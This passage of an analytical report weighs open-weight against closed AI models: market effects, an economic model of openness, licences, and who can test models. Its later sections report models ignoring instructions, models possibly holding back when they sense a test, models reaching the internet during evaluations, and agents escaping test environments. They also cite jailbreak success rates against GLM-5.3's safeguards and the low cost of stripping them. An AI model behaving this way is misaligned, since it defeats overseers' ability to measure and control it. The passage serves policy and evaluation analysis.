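The cost figures for R1 and K3 come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy. For each release, Taboga chose a window of a few days and measured how far prices moved from the close of trading on the first day to the close on the last. The R1 window, 24 to 27 January 2025, starts four days after the release because, according to market commentary, investors reacted late. The K3 window is 15 to 17 July 2026.

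| Price change | R1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Z.AI (listed as Zhipu) | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies bore the losses. Taboga's explanation is that R1 gave investors news about costs. If a company could train and run a strong model with few chips, Nvidia would sell fewer of them. K3 cost about as much to use as other leading models, so investors learned only that there was another good supplier. The heaviest losses fell on Z.AI and MiniMax, two Chinese laboratories that sell similar models and have little other business. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open-weight models,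 but they own cloud services and have many existing customers, and their shares barely moved.

This counts against the view that releasing weights opens the market to challengers. Z.AI and MiniMax are both challengers that publish weights, and Z.AI had the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3 arrived. On Taboga's reading, K3 hurt other newcomers more than it hurt the established American companies.

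The evidence is weak, though. These are raw price changes around two events, with no adjustment for anything else that was happening. Both windows fell in earnings season, and the July one also coincided with a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga warns that the figures aren't upper limits on the effect of the releases, because other news could have masked part of it. Choosing the window to fit the days when commentators noticed a reaction also tends to make the reaction look large. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may be thin. The K3 window closed ten days before the weights came out, so it can't be used to separate the effect of open weights from that of a new competitor.

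*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, a larger study by the economist Daniel Björkegren, comes closer to isolating the effect of openness. It compares 23 open releases with 24 closed ones between late 2022 and 2025. Yields on long-term US government bonds rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical open release and fell by about as much around the typical closed one. Whether the weights were public explained the difference better than the model's performance did, and among the open releases, whether the developer was Chinese made no clear difference. Investors seem to treat the two kinds of release differently, perhaps because they expect open models to spread the gains more widely or to lead more companies to borrow to build their own systems. Alternatively, the release dates may have coincided with unrelated news. Bond yields also don't measure whether any company entered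 a market.

### Usage, revenue and the lag behind closed models

OpenRouter's traffic grew from about half a trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in the week beginning 20 July 2026. Taboga estimates that the share going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%. Nearly all of the fall came in 2026, since the share was still 62% a year after R1. Open models took most of the growth, but the four companies' closed models still handled almost forty times as many tokens at the end as at the start.

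These shares overstate how far open models have spread. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so it attracts customers willing to switch. It doesn't count people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from Anthropic. The other 77% also includes some closed models from smaller companies. Share is measured in tokens, so a model that needs more tokens for the same job gets a larger share.

Token share is also a poor guide to revenue. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, compared with $0.23 for open ones, so they received about 97% of the spending. At those prices, the four American companies' 23% of tokens in July 2026 would have brought them about 71% of the spending. This estimate is rough, because prices have changed and K3 costs far more than the typical open model of 2025, but it shows how companies can lose most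 of the usage and keep most of the revenue. Moonshot's own revenue was running at about $300 million a year in June 2026.

Customers pay more for closed models partly because they are buying more than a model. Taboga lists the other parts of a finished service, such as software that manages the model's work, connections to other programs, search, servers, and a contract with someone to hold responsible. A hospital or bank that downloads a model has no vendor to compensate it. Switching also means rebuilding integrations and retesting prompts. A large enough saving can outweigh these obstacles. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and expected to save several million dollars.

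The capability gap between open and closed models was narrow by July. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that K3 had cut it from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place.

### A formal model of how much to open

How much companies choose to publish depends on competition. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice with a two-period mathematical model. It includes an incumbent developer, an entrant, and a customer (the "deployer") that builds an application on the AI model of one of the two.

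1. In the first period the incumbent is the only supplier. It sets a fee w for each unit of use, which can be high or low, and a level of openness η. Openness includes weights, documentation, tools and the right to adapt the model.
2. The deployer decides how good to make its application. Quality Q costs cQ²/(1+η), so openness makes adaptation cheaper. People use the application in proportion to its quality, and each unit of use earns the deployer θ. Its most profitable choice is Q₁ = (1+η)(θ−w)/2c, which rises with openness and falls with the fee.
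3. Working with the incumbent's model teaches the deployer how to adapt it. In the second period this experience divides the cost of adapting that model by 1+kQ₁, where k is the strength of the learning. The experience is useless with any other model.
4. The entrant arrives in the second period and charges the low fee. The deployer can reuse the tools and technical information that the incumbent published earlier, which divides the cost of adapting the entrant's model by 1+η.
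5. The incumbent now also charges the low fee, and both developers open fully because there is no third period to worry about. The deployer stays with the incumbent if kQ₁ is at least as large as η, in other words if its experience is worth at least as much as the incumbent's published material is worth to a rival.

In the main model, the entrant enters regardless of what the incumbent does, so the incumbent limits openness to keep its customer, not to deter entry. Deterrence appears only in an extension where the entrant must pay to enter and sees the incumbent's terms first.

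The incumbent has three sensible strategies. "Harvest" means opening fully, charging the high fee and letting the customer leave. "Defend" means charging the high fee but restricting openness enough to keep the customer. "Dominate" means charging the low fee, so that the customer uses the model heavily and learns enough to stay even though the model is fairly open. The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its example sets of values (θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5). Welfare is the three companies' combined profits plus the benefit to users.

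| Learning (k) | Best strategy | First fee | First openness | Quality, period 1 | Quality, period 2 | Welfare | Welfare if full openness is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 154 | 154 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 56 | 154 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 13.6 | 159 | 154 |

A rule requiring full openness changes nothing where the incumbent was already fully open, and brings a large gain where the incumbent was restricting openness. It does harm in the last row, where the incumbent was charging a low fee because heavy use would keep the customer loyal. Full openness makes the customer impossible to keep, so the incumbent raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. Quality in the first period falls from 5.4 to 3.1. Quality in the second rises a little because the entrant's model becomes easier to adapt, but not enough to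 make up for the loss. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap".

With these values, the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the upper end of the range analyzed, and in the example it lowers welfare by about 3%. At k = 0.20, the same rule nearly triples welfare. The trap can also disappear if some of the deployer's experience carries over to the entrant's model. When entry is costly, a mandate that stops the incumbent from shutting out the entrant can raise welfare. The paper shows that compulsory openness can backfire when the regulator ignores prices, but it gives little reason to expect this to be common.

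The model also holds each developer's technical ability fixed and leaves out safety, so it can't show whether openness speeds or slows research. It does show that the effect of disclosure depends on who receives the material. A developer can give material to a regulator in confidence without helping rivals as publication would, so inspection and competition can call for different rules.

Moonshot had few loyal customers to lose when it released K3, so it resembles the entrant more than the incumbent. Meta's situation is closer to the incumbent's dilemma. It published Llama's weights through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without open weights, so releasing one model's weights does not commit a company to doing the same for later models.

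### The GLM-5.3 licence

A developer can also publish weights but restrict who may make money from them. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) points out that in 2026 Google and Meta adopted Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few conditions, while leading Chinese developers adopted stricter ones. Z.AI had released GLM-5.2 under the similarly permissive MIT licence, but wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3, whose weights it published in late August.

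Most of the new text follows the MIT licence, but it adds one condition. A company must pass a security review by Z.AI before using GLM-5.3 commercially if it or any affiliate runs a business that gives others access to models and their combined revenue exceeds $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months. Z.AI decides the scope and method of the review, within reason. noze's *GLM-5.3*, an Italian firm's reading of the licence file, gives the same terms. It says that a product with the model built into a particular feature doesn't count as selling access, and neither does a service that merely passes requests to someone else's host.

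The condition therefore depends on the size of the whole group, not its hosting business. Amazon would need a review even if it served GLM-5.3 to only ten customers, while an independent host with $9 billion in revenue would not. The English text doesn't define "affiliates", which Brand and Lambert say adds uncertainty. Z.AI also released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the plain MIT licence. By 2 September users had downloaded it 441,000 times, compared with 94,000 for the full model.

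For almost everyone, GLM-5.3 is as free to use as its predecessor. The few companies that need permission own much of the world's computing capacity and are the most able to undercut Z.AI's hosted service. Large American cloud companies may not want a Chinese supplier on the Entity List examining their security. If they refuse, GLM-5.3 loses some of its biggest potential hosts, although anyone can still download it.

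The review is an odd safety measure because it covers the largest hosts, which tend to have the largest security teams, but not the small hosts that might ignore abuse. It also doesn't reach criminals who run their own copies. There is still some reason to review the largest hosts, since they reach the most users and a weakness in their monitoring could do the most damage. Z.AI could have written a security condition for every commercial host, though it would have struggled to enforce it.

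### Ball and Stout on investment at the frontier

Even if released weights help newcomers today, they could weaken the incentive to train the next generation of models. Dean Ball made this argument on X on 17 July, in a post that the critic onusoz (2026) copied in full. Ball had advised the Trump White House on AI and now leads OpenAI's work on "strategic futures". He praised K3, rating it about level with the best public models of early 2026 for coding, but called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage spending on AI infrastructure. He thought that if open models dominated the market, private companies might stop paying for frontier training and leave the state to provide AI as a public service, which he called "full AI communism".

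According to Chizhik (2026) in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development*, Ball later narrowed the claim. He accepted that open models spread existing abilities about as fast as closed ones, but said that open models slow the advance of the frontier. Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, replied that applying AI to real problems is also a form of acceleration.

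The argument depends on how long a developer can profit from being ahead. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and brings in an extra $150 million a month until an equally good open model appears. A nine-month lead earns the developer $1.35 billion, which more than covers the training run, but a four-month lead earns only $600 million, which doesn't. These numbers are invented, but Lambert's estimate suggests that leads have shortened by roughly that proportion.

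Kristian Stout, in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), rejects both of Ball's conclusions. He argues that when one layer of a technology becomes cheap, the profits move to other layers. Linux is free, for example, yet Android and much of the cloud business run on it. Private companies can also supply public goods, as they do with open-source software, so free models needn't lead to state provision. His sharpest point is that Ball can't claim the frontier is both valuable and doomed by open weights. If customers keep paying for frontier abilities, free substitutes are little threat, and if they stop, they have decided that those abilities aren't worth the price.

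That dilemma is too simple, because a frontier model can be very valuable to its users and still lose money for its developer if others offer an equivalent before the developer recovers its costs. In the example above, customers pay $150 million a month, but the investment fails because the payments stop too soon. Patents address much the same problem. Stout's argument about who might fund open models is stronger. Nvidia and the cloud companies have reason to pay for open models that earn nothing directly, because wider use brings them business. It is less clear whether they would pay for the most expensive ones, because unlike Linux, which grew from many contributions, a frontier model needs one very large investment up front.

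Events since R1 don't support the strong version of Ball's claim. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, while cheap open models were spreading. That doesn't rule out a weaker effect, since spending might have grown faster without them, and Nvidia's chips run models as well as train them. Ball has conceded the short-term argument but stands by the long-term one, which nobody can test yet. He works for a company that would benefit if people believed it. But Lambert, who favours open models, agrees with his economic argument. Lambert expects open models to cut closed laboratories' profits and make it harder for them to raise money, though not enough to topple OpenAI or Anthropic.

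### Concentrated power and racing

Lambert thinks this slowdown would be good for society because it would give people more time to deal with new AI abilities and leave less power with companies that he doubts could safely control the technology alone. Ball presents the same slowdown as a drawback. Someone who fears that AI is advancing too fast could therefore accept Ball's economic argument and reach the opposite conclusion about open weights.

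Released weights spread power over existing models, since neither Moonshot nor any single host can cut off everyone who uses K3. Power over future models is more concentrated, because it belongs to whoever can pay to train them. Moonshot joined that group by training K3, and would have joined it even if it had kept the weights closed. Releasing the weights helps others join the group to the extent that they can build on K3.

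Additional capable suppliers could make racing worse or better. A developer with a nine-month lead can spend two months on safety tests and still be far ahead. With a four-month lead, the same tests use up half of it, and a nervous company may cut them short. But if a lead earns less money, developers have less reason to rush to get one. The pressure to race probably rises when customers quickly switch to whichever model is slightly better, and falls when they stay with their current model or settle for a cheaper one.

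Events in the weeks after K3's release fit the first possibility but don't prove it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within days, and Google also released new models. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories hold finished models in reserve to answer competitors' releases, but Taboga found no public evidence of this. If Anthropic had already completed its tests, releasing the model quickly didn't reduce safety. It's impossible to tell from release dates alone whether a company skipped a test or released a model it had been holding back.

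Slower investment would also not help everyone who needs time. Lambert supports open models, but he wants the most capable models to stay behind a provider's controls for several months before similar ones are free to download. He calls this gap a natural buffer, which gives developers and governments time to learn what a new model can do and prepare for it. K3 shortened the buffer immediately, whereas any slowdown in frontier spending would take years to show. By his estimate, a laboratory that found a dangerous ability in its hosted model in July 2026 could expect a downloadable equivalent between October and December.

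## GLM-5.3, GPT-6.2 Astra and who can test a model

A buffer of a few months helps only if somebody tests the hosted model and finds its dangerous abilities in that time. Developers test their own models, but they also want good results, so outside testers matter. In September 2026 Anthropic studied how much GLM-5.3, the open-weight model of its Chinese rival Z.AI, could help with a cyberattack. It needed no permission because the weights were public. In November the UK AI Security Institute tested whether OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated company network, but it needed OpenAI to give it access.

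### Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3

In April, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at building cyberattacks for a general release. It gave access only to selected defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model with similar abilities has since become available to everyone, including attackers.

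*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports tests of GLM-5.3 in isolated environments, against targets that existed only for the test. In ExploitBench, a model has to turn a known flaw in part of a web browser into a working attack. GLM-5.3 did this in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

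The gaps between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance. Four successes against none could also be luck, though Anthropic treats the step from zero to 4% as crossing a threshold. In a less formal but more persuasive trial, a researcher left GLM-5.3 working on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack.

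Fasano and colleagues also tested the model's safeguards. Simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison is useful for judging which model an attacker would choose. It doesn't show that stolen Claude weights would resist any better, because Anthropic also screens requests automatically and can close accounts (Newsroom America, 2026). People who run their own copy of GLM-5.3 face neither obstacle, and Vonk puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200.

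Z.AI could not have stopped the test, because a developer has no practical way to block an experiment on someone else's machines. Its licence restricts only some commercial uses by large companies. Z.AI had more control before it published the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.AI gave access only to selected security partners when it announced the model in mid-August. If Z.AI had kept that restriction, Anthropic would have needed a competitor's consent to run the test.

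Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in showing that an open one is dangerous, but anyone with enough computing power can check its findings by repeating the work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already published an assessment on 17 September, which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. In October the security firm Irregular found that the model could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, the news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」*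 (2026).

All of these tests measure ability rather than harm. Nathan Lambert, who estimated the buffer, wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the six weeks since its release (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*). He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate disaster, but weak evidence about the longer run, because victims may take months to notice an attack and often can't tell which model the attacker used.

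### The AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra

The institute wanted to know whether a model could break into a well-protected network without human help. Its earlier simulations contained a weakness for the model to find, but the new one, Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

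| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test. With them on, a failure could have meant either that the model was unable to do the task or that it had refused. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that, with the safeguards off, the results don't describe the public version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

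OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, and the institute says its results support that rating. OpenAI defines a "Critical" model as one that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy bears mostly on the second ability. It is limited evidence even of that, because its network has no defenders and is therefore an easier target than a bank with a security team on duty.

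OpenAI could have refused the institute access, limited what the institute did or ended the test halfway. Only OpenAI can let someone else repeat the test under the same conditions, and the new tester would also need the institute's network. The institute worked with a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November, so a customer who bought access today would be testing a different configuration, with the safeguards on.

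Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides some independent support for the institute's finding. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of easy challenges involving real software and hardware and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group. The results confirm a large jump in ability between the two generations, though Irregular is an OpenAI testing partner and also depends on OpenAI for access.

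Tests without safeguards also carry risks. OpenAI has disclosed that its models reached the public internet during outside cyber evaluations. In one set of tests, the institute had intentionally given the models internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. Irregular had meant its tests to be isolated. The developer of a closed model can respond to such incidents by tightening its conditions for testers, but people who test a downloaded model set their own conditions.

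### Levels of evaluation access

Anthropic had a complete copy of the model it tested, while the institute's test required only sending requests to a version without safeguards. These are two of several levels of access, and a test result means little unless the reader knows which level the tester had.

| Access | What the tester does | What this can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
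| Ordinary queries | Uses the service as a customer would | What customers get, including the effect of filters | What the model could do if the filters failed |
| Queries without safeguards | Sends requests to a version that doesn't filter or refuse them | What the model can do when nothing holds it back | How well the public version resists misuse |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on chosen examples | How easily safeguards come off, and abilities that ordinary requests missed | How the model came by those abilities |
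| Internal activations | Reads the numbers the model computes while handling a request | Signs of something the answers conceal, such as whether the model recognises a test | Much of their meaning, which researchers can't yet interpret |
| Full weights | Runs, alters and takes apart a copy | Anything about the model itself that the tester has the skill and computing power to find | The training data and the behaviour of the hosted service |
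| Documents about training | Reads records of data, methods and internal tests | Where a fault may have come from, and what the developer knew | How the model behaves in practice, and anything the records omit |

Ordinary queries are the cheapest kind of access and the only kind that shows the product as people use it. But customers may see different behaviour, because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. A university researcher with a clean record could therefore find the model more permissive than a suspected criminal would, and report a weakness that matters less in practice.

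Removing the safeguards gives a better measure of a model's ability, but the test still captures only what the tester manages to bring out. A clumsy setup can make a capable model fail. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and hold back. Fine-tuning that rewards good performance can expose some hidden ability, and a model's activations may contain signs that it is holding back, but researchers can't yet rely on either method to rule this out.

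Access to training documents is independent of the other levels of access, so the levels can't be ranked simply from least to most. A tester can have the full weights without any documentation, or read every internal report without running the model.

The tests of GLM-5.3 show why the documents matter. Z.AI trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. ExploitBench uses known flaws, so if the practice material included those flaws or descriptions of them, the model's score would exaggerate its ability to attack anything new. Nobody can settle this by inspecting the weights. A tester who gets a model to repeat a memorised passage has proved that the passage was in the training data, but it could have been there even if the model fails to repeat it. Anthropic's browser trial largely avoids this problem because the flaws were previously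 unknown. So does Zero Energy, which was new and had no planted route that the model could have learned about.

In the notes that accompanied the weights, noze found that Z.AI had adjusted the time limit in one of its cyber tests to each model's speed, so slower models got more time. That is a reasonable way to compare skill, but it can change how one reads the score, because an attacker in a hurry would care about actual hours.

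Public weights also don't include the safeguards in a developer's hosted service. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.AI said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training affects the weights. Outsiders who download GLM-5.3 can't learn from it how well Z.AI screens its customers' requests, so they can't tell whether the hosted service is safer than a private copy or by how much.

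### How structured access reached researchers

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at Oxford, argued that developers should provide structured access to AI systems instead of publishing the models. People could then use the systems safely without dangerous abilities spreading. Developers would have to limit what people could do with a system and prevent them from bypassing those limits by modifying or copying it, which Shevlane thought cloud services would do best. The main purpose was to control users, and researchers who wanted to examine a model faced the same restrictions as everyone else.

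Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager studied that problem in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023). They classified the kinds of access used in safety research, counted how often published studies had relied on each, and interviewed researchers. They found that lack of access often held research back, and that the access needed varied by field. A study of bias may need only many answers to the same question, while a study of a model's internal workings needs its activations. They therefore recommended research APIs that would give each project the minimum access it needed. This would expose less than publishing the weights, but the developer would still decide who qualified.

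In 2024 Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone are too weak for a serious audit. An auditor who can only send queries has to search for failures largely by guesswork, while one who has the weights can calculate which changes to a query are most likely to make the model fail. It is also hard to study parts of a system separately, or to find out why it went wrong, using only queries. Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have access to internal workings and to documents, code and internal test results.

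One objection to giving auditors a copy of the weights is that each of them could leak it. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors don't need their own copy. They can run their analyses on the developer's servers through a special interface, or work at a secure site under a legal duty of confidence. These arrangements reduce the risk of theft but leave the developer in control of the machines, so auditors have to trust that the model they examine is the one the company will sell.

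Researchers without special permission faced a different obstacle. Companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which testers may need to make. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, asked developers to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith, and not to close their accounts. The second promise is harder to keep, because a criminal can also claim to be a researcher. The paper suggested that independent institutions could vet researchers, or that companies could offer a fair appeal after closing an account.

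American law has not provided this protection. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on generative AI from the copyright rules against bypassing technical locks. The Copyright Office had advised that researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms. Even with an exemption, a company could have closed a tester's account.

European policy has gone further. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 and signed by OpenAI and Anthropic, commits companies with the most capable models to give independent evaluators suitable access. The companies also promise not to retaliate against those evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, if the evaluators meet conditions such as following the company's policy on disclosing flaws. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.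 The promise also doesn't cover everyone who opens an account and tests a model.

People who test open-weight models need such promises less, because no developer can close their accounts. They can still break other laws, for example by letting a model attack a real company's network.

Government bodies and hired firms currently get much of the deepest access to closed models. The AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems since its creation in 2023. It has no legal power to demand access, so it depends on developers' cooperation. It also tests open-weight models, which doesn't require their cooperation. Because it runs the same tests on both kinds of model, it can compare them, and it found that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber ability.

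### Government access before release

A test before release can change what the developer does next. This matters most for open weights, because the developer can't take them back. Yet governments have usually tested open-weight models after release. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.AI published it. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared 23 days after the weights did. The UK institute, by contrast, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI launched it.

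The difference comes from developers' choices and political relations rather than technical limits. Z.AI could have sent CAISI a private copy of GLM-5.3 in August, just as it gave access to the security partners it chose. But a Chinese company may not want to do that for an American agency, and American officials may not want to ask for a copy.

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. If CAISI needs about three weeks for an assessment, as it did for the two GLM models, 30 days is enough to run existing tests but leaves little time to fix the problems they find. It is far too short to build a new test like Zero Energy. The framework also leaves out published open models, so it does little about the releases that are hardest to undo.

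Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system now exists in practice, although the order disclaims any intention to create one. The export controls that took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline came in the same month as the order, and OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies may reasonably wonder how the government would respond if they declined to volunteer.

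Outsiders also can't tell how thorough these reviews are. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was refusing in early November to release information about the framework. This kind of access may inform officials while rivals, researchers and customers learn nothing new.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Under the EU's AI Act, it can require access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also demand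 documents.

The Commission's power to demand documents could be its most useful one for an open-weight model. The Commission doesn't need Z.AI's help to run GLM-5.3, but it can't learn from the weights what Z.AI trained the model on. Z.AI might refuse to answer, but it would risk a fine and the loss of European customers. Like the proposed American ban, a restriction on sales would affect hosts but not private copies.

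The Commission generally evaluates a model when the documents it has received are insufficient or when it suspects a serious risk, not as a routine check before release. The evaluation may therefore come long after customers have started to use the model. Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems.

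### Do more testers find more faults?

The July letter's comparison with open-source software draws on an older argument, which the programmer Eric Raymond summed up as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

Many testers can together have a good chance of finding a fault that each would probably miss. Suppose n testers work independently, and each has a probability p of finding a particular fault. The probability that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If each has only a 2% chance, 100 testers have an 87% chance between them. About 34 of these testers would match a well-equipped laboratory with a 50% chance of finding the fault.

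The formula assumes that people test the model independently. If all 100 run the same popular benchmark, they will mostly find or miss the same things, and their combined chance may be little better than 2%. The formula also counts only the people who actually test the model, rather than everyone who could. Anyone could read the code of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, but the serious flaw known as Heartbleed remained in it for two years before researchers disclosed it in 2014. Many companies used OpenSSL, but very few paid anyone to check it.

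Adding testers doesn't help if p is zero. People with the weights of GLM-5.3 can't find a fault in Z.AI's account monitoring, however many of them there are. One institute with special access took four days to measure what GPT-6.2 Astra does without safeguards, but a million ordinary customers could not have measured it because p is zero for them too.

Anthropic, CAISI, Irregular and Japan's institute all tested GLM-5.3's cyber abilities, and their results broadly agree. The additional testers made that finding more reliable, which was valuable given Anthropic's interests. They did less to reveal new kinds of fault, since they were mostly looking for the same one. In separate tests, however, Irregular reported that the model repeatedly ignored instructions. That finding could matter to a business with no interest in hacking, and it supports the argument for many testers better than another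 cyber score would.

Overall, the argument holds for faults in the model itself, when the testers have different skills and interests and someone pays for their time. Public weights make this variety possible. The developer of a closed model can get some of it by admitting many different testers, but will probably be slower to invite those it expects to be hostile.

### What happens after someone finds a fault

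Critics reply that finding a fault in released weights doesn't repair the copies people have already downloaded. The developer of a hosted model can keep testing and repairing it. According to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, people inside and outside the company look for ways past the safeguards, and OpenAI fixes what they find, then repeats the old attacks to check that they still fail. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra still failed to refuse roughly one in twelve, but OpenAI can continue to improve the service.

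People with copies of GLM-5.3 can ignore a corrected version, and whether they do depends largely on whom the fault hurts. A business has a strong reason to update if the model writes insecure software. But if the model's safeguards are weak, honest users may not care, and an attacker will prefer the old copy. The critics' reply is therefore strong for the faults Anthropic reported, but much weaker for ordinary defects that users want fixed.

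The same difference affects when testers should publish. Security researchers usually report a flaw privately and wait for the maker to correct it before telling the public. Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), with standard reports and a way to pass them to every developer whose models may share the fault. Waiting gives no lasting protection when the flaw is a weak safeguard in released weights, because people who intend to misuse the model can keep using the uncorrected version. A tester can still leave out details that would make an attack easier.

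Knowing about a fault in GLM-5.3 is useful even if nobody can repair it. Hosts can add their own filters, and customers can choose another model. Software companies can check their products for flaws that an attacker might find with GLM-5.3, and can use the model itself to do so. Z.AI argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have such tools, not only the partners of a few closed laboratories. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but conclude that its weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do.

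A developer that can repair a hosted model won't necessarily do so. The UK institute can report a problem to OpenAI but can't order it to delay a launch, and a tester who depends on the company for access may hesitate to criticise it in public. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" but released it because it judged the safeguards sufficient. Outsiders can test some of those safeguards as customers, but most can't test the model without them.

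The best time to find weak safeguards in an open-weight model is before its weights are published. In August, Z.AI's security partners had access to GLM-5.3 before the public did. Z.AI had set a deadline of 28 August for publishing the weights and released them three days early. The restricted period lasted about eleven days, half the time CAISI later took to assess the model.

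## Claude Fable 5, Cursor and the refusal of hosted models to rivals

Z.AI lost control over who used GLM-5.3 when it published the weights, but a company that doesn't publish its weights can still choose its customers. It can use that power to withhold dangerous abilities from criminals or useful ones from competitors, and outsiders may struggle to tell which it is doing. In June 2026 Anthropic limited how much its new model, Claude Fable 5, would help with AI research. In August OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that a rival had just bought. Both companies cited safety, at least in part.

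### One model in two versions

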